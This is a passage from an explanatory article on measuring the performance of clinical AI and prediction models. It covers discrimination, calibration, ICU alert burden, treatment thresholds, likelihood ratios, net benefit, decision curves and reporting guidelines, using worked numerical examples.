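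| Complication | New model's AUROC | Best simpler model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Myelodysplastic syndrome (a bone marrow disease) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Fungal infection | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Bacterial infection | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The new model discriminated better than the others but was not visibly better calibrated. Before comparing calibration, Lübberstedt and colleagues applied Platt scaling to all three models, which fits a curve that turns scores into probabilities, using patients outside the training data. Afterwards all three were well calibrated, and their calibration plots overlapped closely. A hospital could therefore also get accurate average risks from logistic regression, but for some complications the new model would better distinguish patients who develop them from those who don't.

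The largest gain is also the least certain because it depends on only 21 cases of myelodysplastic syndrome. The AUROC was 0.93 among patients with ovarian cancer and 0.50 among those with myeloma.

Pooling groups of patients can have the same effect as pooling days. For metastatic disease, the AUROC was 0.73 for all patients together, but 0.61 within myeloma and 0.64 within ovarian cancer. In the ovarian cancer group, 28% of patients had recorded secondary tumours in the lungs and digestive organs, compared with 1% in the myeloma group, so a model could order many pairs correctly just from which cancer each patient had.

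### ATLAS

Nobody can observe a real patient's true survival curve, because each patient has only one outcome. Nissen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, therefore simulated patients from known rules, so they could calculate each patient's true curve at any landmark.

ATLAS predicts a patient's next state of health from the states so far, adds that state to the history and repeats until the simulated patient dies, drops out or reaches the end of the study. It runs this simulation 10,000 times for each patient. The Kaplan–Meier curve of the 10,000 simulated futures is the patient's predicted survival curve.

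In one experiment, simulated patients moved between healthy, sick and sicker states over 30 steps. The longer they stayed sick, the more likely they were to get worse, and from step 24 a second consecutive step in the sickest state was fatal. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true curves, in percentage points.

| Model | At the start | At step 20 | At step 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
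| Best version of ATLAS | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Best other model that received the history | 1.3 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Best model that received only the starting data | 0.9 | 13.7 | 15.1 |

Models without the history did badly at later landmarks because they couldn't distinguish patients who had started out alike. If two such patients now have survival probabilities of 90% and 50%, a model that gives both the same probability will be wrong by at least 20 percentage points on average.

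This kind of error reflects both the order and the size of the predicted risks, and Nissen and colleagues warn that a model with good concordance can still predict inaccurate curves. Their test may favour ATLAS, however, because the simulated patients changed state one step at a time, as ATLAS assumes. A simpler regression model did even better when they gave it the right summary of the history, including the current state and the time spent in it. With real patients, nobody knows the right summary in advance. Nissen and colleagues have not yet tested ATLAS on real records.

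### Alerts in intensive care

Staff who receive a model's alerts need to know how many to expect and how early they will come. The alert rate is the number of alerts per prediction or patient-day. The lead time is the time from an alert to either the event or the treatment the event requires.

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting deterioration within 24 hours, which happened in 2.8% of cases. At the chosen threshold, the sensitivity was 27% and the specificity 97.7%. In 1,000 predictions, the model would give about 30 alerts, of which 7 or 8 would be correct, and it would miss about 20 of the 28 deteriorations. Although the LR+ is about 12, most alerts are false because deterioration is rare.

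The workload then depends on how often the model runs. If a unit with 20 patients ran it every hour and the same rates held, staff would get about 14 alerts a day, 11 of them false. The software could interrupt staff less often by combining repeated alerts for the same patient.

*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) measured lead time as the interval between an alert and the recorded start of treatment, and found a median of 4.8 hours. Three physicians also rated the timing of the alerts. Alerts up to six hours before treatment averaged 3.90, compared with 3.61 for the time when treatment actually began. Alerts more than 12 hours ahead averaged 2.73, below the study's threshold for acceptable timing. Earlier alerts are therefore not always better, although these comparisons are rough because each group contained between 2 and 12 pairs of alerts and treatments.

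Lead time can't be judged without the alert rate. A system that gave an alert every hour for every patient would warn of every event far in advance, but staff would soon ignore it. Accurate forecasts of vital signs don't guarantee useful alerts. Nie and colleagues' model predicted six vital signs over the next six hours, and its 95% prediction intervals contained 95.8% of the later measurements. But a risk score calculated from those forecasts had an AUROC of 0.60 for the target event, compared with 0.65 for a model trained directly on that event.

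## From test accuracy and ranking to a treatment decision

Suppose a positive AI result raises the chance that a mole is a melanoma to 9%. To decide whether to remove the mole, the doctor has to weigh the harm of missing a melanoma against the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A likelihood ratio doesn't account for either harm. The C-index is even less useful for this decision, because it depends only on the order of patients' risks.

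### Treatment thresholds

In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer proposed a way to calculate how probable a disease should be before a doctor treats it. "Treatment" can mean any intervention, including a biopsy. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the calculation. The benefit B is how much better off a person with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm H is how much worse off a person without the disease is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

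p / (1 − p) = H / B

so the treatment threshold is

t = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Treatment does more good than harm, on average, when the patient's probability of disease is above a threshold. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, which makes the threshold 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

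Choosing a threshold also involves a judgement about harms. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each advanced operation on a woman with cancer. They consulted clinicians from several countries and found that reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (up to three for every two cancers).

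Doctors' stated treatment thresholds can be much higher than calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies and found that most physicians said they wouldn't treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment were about 2% to 3%. Doctors may consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated tuberculosis. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including regret and cost in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the professionals' own figure was 52.5%.

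Prognostic models need a slightly different threshold, because the event they predict is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the usual formula can then count the same outcome twice. They instead compare the patient's risk without treatment with

t = (harm of treatment × its relative importance) / relative risk reduction

Suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots. For a patient who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad, the drug is worth taking if the risk of a clot is above 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is three times as bad as a clot, the threshold is 7.5%. A model's C-index doesn't show whether the model puts the right patients above either threshold.

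### The likelihood ratio needed to change a decision

Once a doctor has a threshold and a pre-test probability, the likelihood ratio needed to reach the threshold is

required LR = threshold odds / pre-test odds

In a hypothetical skin clinic, 2% of the moles that doctors examine are melanomas, and a biopsy is worthwhile if the probability of melanoma is at least 10%. The pre-test odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, and the threshold odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. A positive result therefore justifies a biopsy only if its likelihood ratio is at least 0.111/0.0204, or 5.4. An AI tool with a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.82, the pooled figures from the skin-lesion meta-analysis, has an LR+ of 0.89/0.18, or 4.9. A positive result from this tool raises the probability of melanoma to 9.2%, just below the 10% threshold for a biopsy.

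The 95% confidence interval for the pooled LR+ ran from 3.69 to 6.82, so the true ratio could be above 5.4. The clinic could also ask for the tool's score instead of a positive or negative result, and biopsy only moles in score bands with an interval likelihood ratio above 5.4.

The same formula applies to ruling out a disease. If a mole has a 30% chance of being melanoma, a negative result must have a likelihood ratio below 0.26 to bring the probability under 10%. The tool's LR− is 0.13, which lowers the probability to 5%.

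The tool can therefore change the decision only for moles with a pre-test probability between 2.2% and 45%. Below that range, even a positive result leaves the probability under 10%, and above it, even a negative result leaves the probability over 10%. De Rooij and colleagues call the lower limit the test threshold and the upper limit the test-treatment threshold. If the test is expensive or harmful, it is worth doing over a narrower range.

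These limits depend heavily on how urgently a patient needs treatment. One study in the tuberculosis review gave invented cases of patients with HIV to clinicians in South Africa and inferred the clinicians' thresholds from their decisions. The limits below are for Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid genetic test for tuberculosis.

| Hospital patient | Treatment threshold | Test threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
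|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 79.6% | 8.2% | 97% |
| Unstable | 3.4% | 0.08% | 23% |

If a stable patient has a 30% chance of tuberculosis, the test result should determine whether the doctor starts treatment. If an unstable patient has the same 30% chance, the doctor should treat even after a negative result, because the patient still has about a 5% chance of tuberculosis, which is enough to justify treatment when the patient is unstable. The test has the same likelihood ratios in both cases, but it affects the decision only for the stable patient.

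Guideline panels can use thresholds to decide how accurate a test must be. *Application of GRADE*, for example, describes how a panel on cow's milk allergy estimated the probabilities at which its members would start treatment or stop testing.

### Net benefit

A required likelihood ratio concerns one patient. To evaluate a tool across a whole clinic, researchers can use net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false positives from the benefit of true positives:

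net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients, and t/(1 − t) is the threshold odds, which equal H/B. At a 10% threshold, each false positive therefore counts as one ninth of a true positive.

Of 1,000 moles in the hypothetical clinic, 20 are melanomas. The AI tool flags about 18 of them, along with about 176 of the 980 benign moles. Using the unrounded figures, the net benefit is

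17.8/1,000 − (176.4/1,000) × 1/9 = −0.002

Biopsying no moles has a net benefit of 0, and biopsying every mole the tool flags is slightly worse by this measure.

Net benefit and the required likelihood ratio give the same answer because the ratio of true to false positives is the post-test odds. Net benefit is above 0 when

TP/FP > t/(1 − t)

which means that the post-test odds are higher than the threshold odds. Here they are 0.101 and 0.111. If melanoma were more common, or if the clinic accepted more unnecessary biopsies for each melanoma found, the tool would pass.

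| Melanoma prevalence | Biopsy threshold | LR needed | Net benefit of using the tool | Net benefit of biopsying every mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5.4 | −0.002 | −0.089 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.026 | −0.056 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.6 | 0.009 | −0.032 |

A net benefit of 0.009 is equivalent to finding nine melanomas per 1,000 moles with no unnecessary biopsies. But dermatologists already decide which moles to biopsy, so the tool also has to do better than them. If they found 16 of the 20 melanomas and did 80 unnecessary biopsies, their net benefit at the 5% threshold would be 0.012, higher than the tool's.

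Some researchers choose a cut-off using the Youden index, which also involves a judgment about harms. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximizing it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight and implies that the best threshold is the prevalence. In the skin clinic that would be 2%, so doctors would have to accept up to 49 unnecessary biopsies for each melanoma.

### Decision curves

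Patients and doctors disagree about which threshold to use, so researchers usually calculate net benefit at several thresholds. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It also shows the net benefit of treating nobody, which is always 0, and of treating everybody. The net benefit of treating everybody equals the prevalence at a threshold of 0 and falls to 0 when the threshold reaches the prevalence.

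*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the vertical axis of a decision curve as "benefit" and the horizontal axis, which shows the threshold probability, as "preference". People who worry most about missing the disease will look at low thresholds, and those who worry most about unnecessary treatment will look at higher ones. A model is worth using if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences.

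In the skin clinic with 2% prevalence, the tool does better than both biopsying nothing and biopsying everything at thresholds between 0.3% and 9.2%. These limits are the probabilities of melanoma after a negative and a positive result, respectively. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) likewise uses predictive values and calibration to explain where decision curves cross.

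A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a large gain in net benefit over treating everyone. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 and a net benefit of 0.443 at the 10% threshold. Performing advanced surgery on all 894 women would have had nearly the same net benefit, 0.428, because almost half of them had cancer. The difference of 0.014 is still useful, because it is equivalent to avoiding about 130 unnecessary advanced operations per 1,000 women without missing any more cancers.

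For a model that predicts probabilities, the threshold determines both who gets treated and how much each false positive counts, so calibration errors can lower net benefit. In the earlier example, three patients have true heart attack risks of 40%, 20% and 10%. With a treatment threshold of 15%, the accurate model has an expected net benefit of 0.118. The model that halves every risk has the same C-index, but its expected net benefit is 0.098, the same as treating all three patients.

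Decision curves can also help when one model discriminates better but is less well calibrated than another. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model had an AUROC of 0.67 and the PCPT model 0.61, but Sunnybrook was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from these facts alone which model would lead to better decisions.

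In their benchmark of models for competing events, Sierra and colleagues found that the usefulness of five-year predictions varied between datasets. All the models had similar decision curves for the breast cancer registry, with higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one up to a threshold of about 50%. For data from the Framingham heart study, a random survival forest and a neural network called DeSurv reached a maximum net benefit of about 0.020, and the other models did worse at the same threshold. On two further datasets, the models were of little use for decisions.

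### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit depends on a subjective threshold, which is a reasonable objection to using it. The tuberculosis studies show how far apart plausible thresholds can be, and a model may look useful at 3% but not at 30%. Choosing a measure without an explicit threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because the clinic still has to decide whom to treat. A decision curve at least lets readers apply their own threshold.

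*Decision curve analysis revisited* makes the more technical complaint that the difference in net benefit between two tests depends on how the outcome is coded. It compares a test that has 90% sensitivity and specificity with one that has 99% of each, in a group where half the people have the disease. At a 10% threshold, the better test's net benefit is higher by 0.05. If researchers instead count people correctly left untreated and subtract a penalty for missed cases, the difference is 0.45. But both versions rank the tests in the same order, and at this threshold nine true negatives are worth one true positive, so 0.05 and 0.45 are the same gain in different units.

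The units of net benefit are a bigger problem when a model guides several decisions. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) discusses a cardiovascular model that doctors use both to prescribe statins and to enrol patients in a lifestyle programme. Adding the two net benefits would treat a true positive as equally valuable in both decisions. If the programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, its net benefit should count half as much.

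They find a similar problem with averaging net benefit over patients with different thresholds. Suppose half the patients have a threshold of 10%, and the benefit and harm of treatment are both tiny for them. The other half have a threshold of 11%, and the decision is a matter of life and death. A simple average weights both groups equally, although nearly all the good or harm is in the second group.

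The continuous net benefit weights each threshold by how much is at stake there. With one choice of weights, comparing two models this way is the same as comparing their Brier scores. Those weights are greatest at a threshold of 50%, while most medical decisions have thresholds much closer to 0% or 100%. This helps explain why a model with a better Brier score may not lead to better decisions. However, researchers have to choose the weights, which is harder than choosing a range of thresholds.

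Some researchers prefer expected cost, which adds up the harms of false negatives and false positives. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with cost curves, which plot this kind of loss. Van Calster and colleagues explain that expected cost separates the harms from the cut-off, so researchers fix the harms first and then look for the cut-off with the lowest expected cost. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer counted as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the best cut-off was 6% instead of 10%. ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, and the lower cut-off partly compensated for that. Expected cost therefore shows what a hospital could achieve by adjusting the cut-off, while net benefit shows what happens if doctors use the predicted probabilities without adjusting for such errors.

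Net benefit also can't establish that using a model helps patients. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues define a true positive as a treated person who would have had the event without treatment. Researchers can't observe this in patients who received the treatment. Net benefit can help researchers decide which models to test in a trial that measures patient outcomes, but it can't replace the trial. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call for this kind of trial evidence.

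### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the guideline by Collins and colleagues for reporting prediction model studies, has 27 main items. Under the guideline, researchers should specify and justify every performance measure they use, such as measures of discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. They should also explain how they chose any threshold and report results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The glossary lists the C statistic as the typical measure of discrimination for yes-or-no outcomes and the C-index for time-to-event outcomes. The checklist doesn't mention likelihood ratios. It also doesn't require a C-index, because TRIPOD+AI covers how to report a study, not which methods to use.

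*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates of accuracy and their precision among the items to report, but doesn't specify a measure. It also lists a cross-tabulation of the tool's results, or their distribution, against the reference standard. Readers can calculate the positive and negative likelihood ratios from a complete table, and interval likelihood ratios from a detailed distribution of scores.

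Several other STARD-AI items help readers decide whether those ratios apply to their own patients. They cover how severe the disease was, which other conditions the people without it had, and whether the mix of cases resembles what doctors will see in practice. Researchers should also state whether they chose each cut-off in advance.

Van Calster and colleagues go further and recommend specific measures. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It assesses 32 measures and calls four things essential:

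- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the event

Likelihood ratios are not among the 32 measures. The guidance allows sensitivity and specificity, or the two predictive values, as optional additions if researchers report them in pairs. It advises against the diagnostic odds ratio. It doesn't assess the C-index for event times. Lillelund and colleagues want researchers to supplement that index with measures of calibration and prediction error.

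The main objection to classification measures is that an inaccurate model can score better than a perfect one. Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients whose true probabilities they knew and used a 10% threshold. A model that gave the true probabilities classified 41% of patients correctly. A distorted model, which divided every probability below 50% by ten and pushed the rest close to 1, classified 74% correctly. But its net benefit was 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the true probabilities.

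Likelihood ratios at a fixed threshold have the same weakness. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's underestimated probabilities, more women crossed the 10% threshold. Sensitivity rose from 95.4% to 98.4%, but specificity fell from 64.3% to 41.5%. The LR+ therefore fell from 2.7 to 1.7, although the predictions had become more accurate. Net benefit barely changed (0.443 before and 0.444 after). A high LR+ at a fixed threshold is a poor reason to prefer one model over another, though doctors can still use it to update a patient's odds.

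Van Calster and colleagues also consider predictive values more useful to doctors than sensitivity and specificity. Their view is most convincing for a hospital that has measured predictive values in its own patients, because Deeks and Altman warn about borrowing them from other studies.

The guidelines differ on confidence intervals too. TRIPOD+AI recommends them for all performance estimates, while Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for net benefit. They argue that a decision should follow the best available estimate, even if it is not statistically significant. That is sensible for a doctor who has to act today, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool or wait for a larger study needs to know how uncertain the estimate is.

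### Regulators

The European Union's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, which covers tests on samples such as blood, lists the likelihood ratio as an example of clinical performance, along with sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. AI tools that analyze scans or photographs generally come under a separate regulation on medical devices.

In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), three scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommend different measures for different types of device output. For positive or negative results, their preferred measures include LR+ and LR−, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. For devices that sort patients into several risk groups, they suggest the risk before and after the result and a likelihood ratio for each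 group. For continuous probabilities, they suggest calibration plots, ROC curves and decision curves. Their paper isn't binding FDA guidance.

They also recommend external validation, with the algorithm fixed beforehand. A study can set a performance goal in advance and require the confidence limit to meet it. If the hypothetical skin clinic required an LR+ of at least 5.4, the pooled skin tools would fail, because the lower limit of their confidence interval is 3.69.

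Chen and colleagues warn that a device can look more accurate if it rejects difficult images. Suppose a tool rejects 20 of 100 images from people with a disease and 45 of 900 from people without it. If it detects the disease in 76 of the 80 remaining images, its sensitivity appears to be 95%, but it has detected only 76% of all cases. Chen and colleagues suggest treating "ungradable" as a third result with its own likelihood ratio. In this example, the ratio is 0.20/0.05, or 4, so a rejected image is evidence of disease.

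### Choosing measures for a clinical question

A patient who asks about their own risk needs a calibrated probability, and it helps to know how certain that probability is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a 54-year-old with a head injury. The CRASH model estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The risk is high anywhere in that range. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, the doctor might not rely on the model.

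Researchers disagree about whether to show patients such intervals. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues that a consultant had quoted a 70% chance of survival, and that knowing the uncertainty in that figure might have changed the choice of treatment. Riley and colleagues want models to provide the interval but accept that some patients won't want to hear it.

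The table matches four common clinical questions to the measures that help answer them.

| Clinical question | Main measure | What else the doctor or hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a negative result rule out the disease? | LR− with its confidence interval | The pre-test probability, and the probability below which it is safe to stop |
| Does a positive result justify treatment? | LR+, or the interval likelihood ratio for the patient's score | The pre-test probability and the treatment threshold; net benefit for a policy covering many patients |
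| Which patients should come first? | C-index or AUROC among the patients competing for places | The share of events among those selected, and evidence that they benefit from treatment |
| What risk should the doctor tell the patient? | Calibration plot for the relevant period and similar patients | The patient's predicted probability and its uncertainty |
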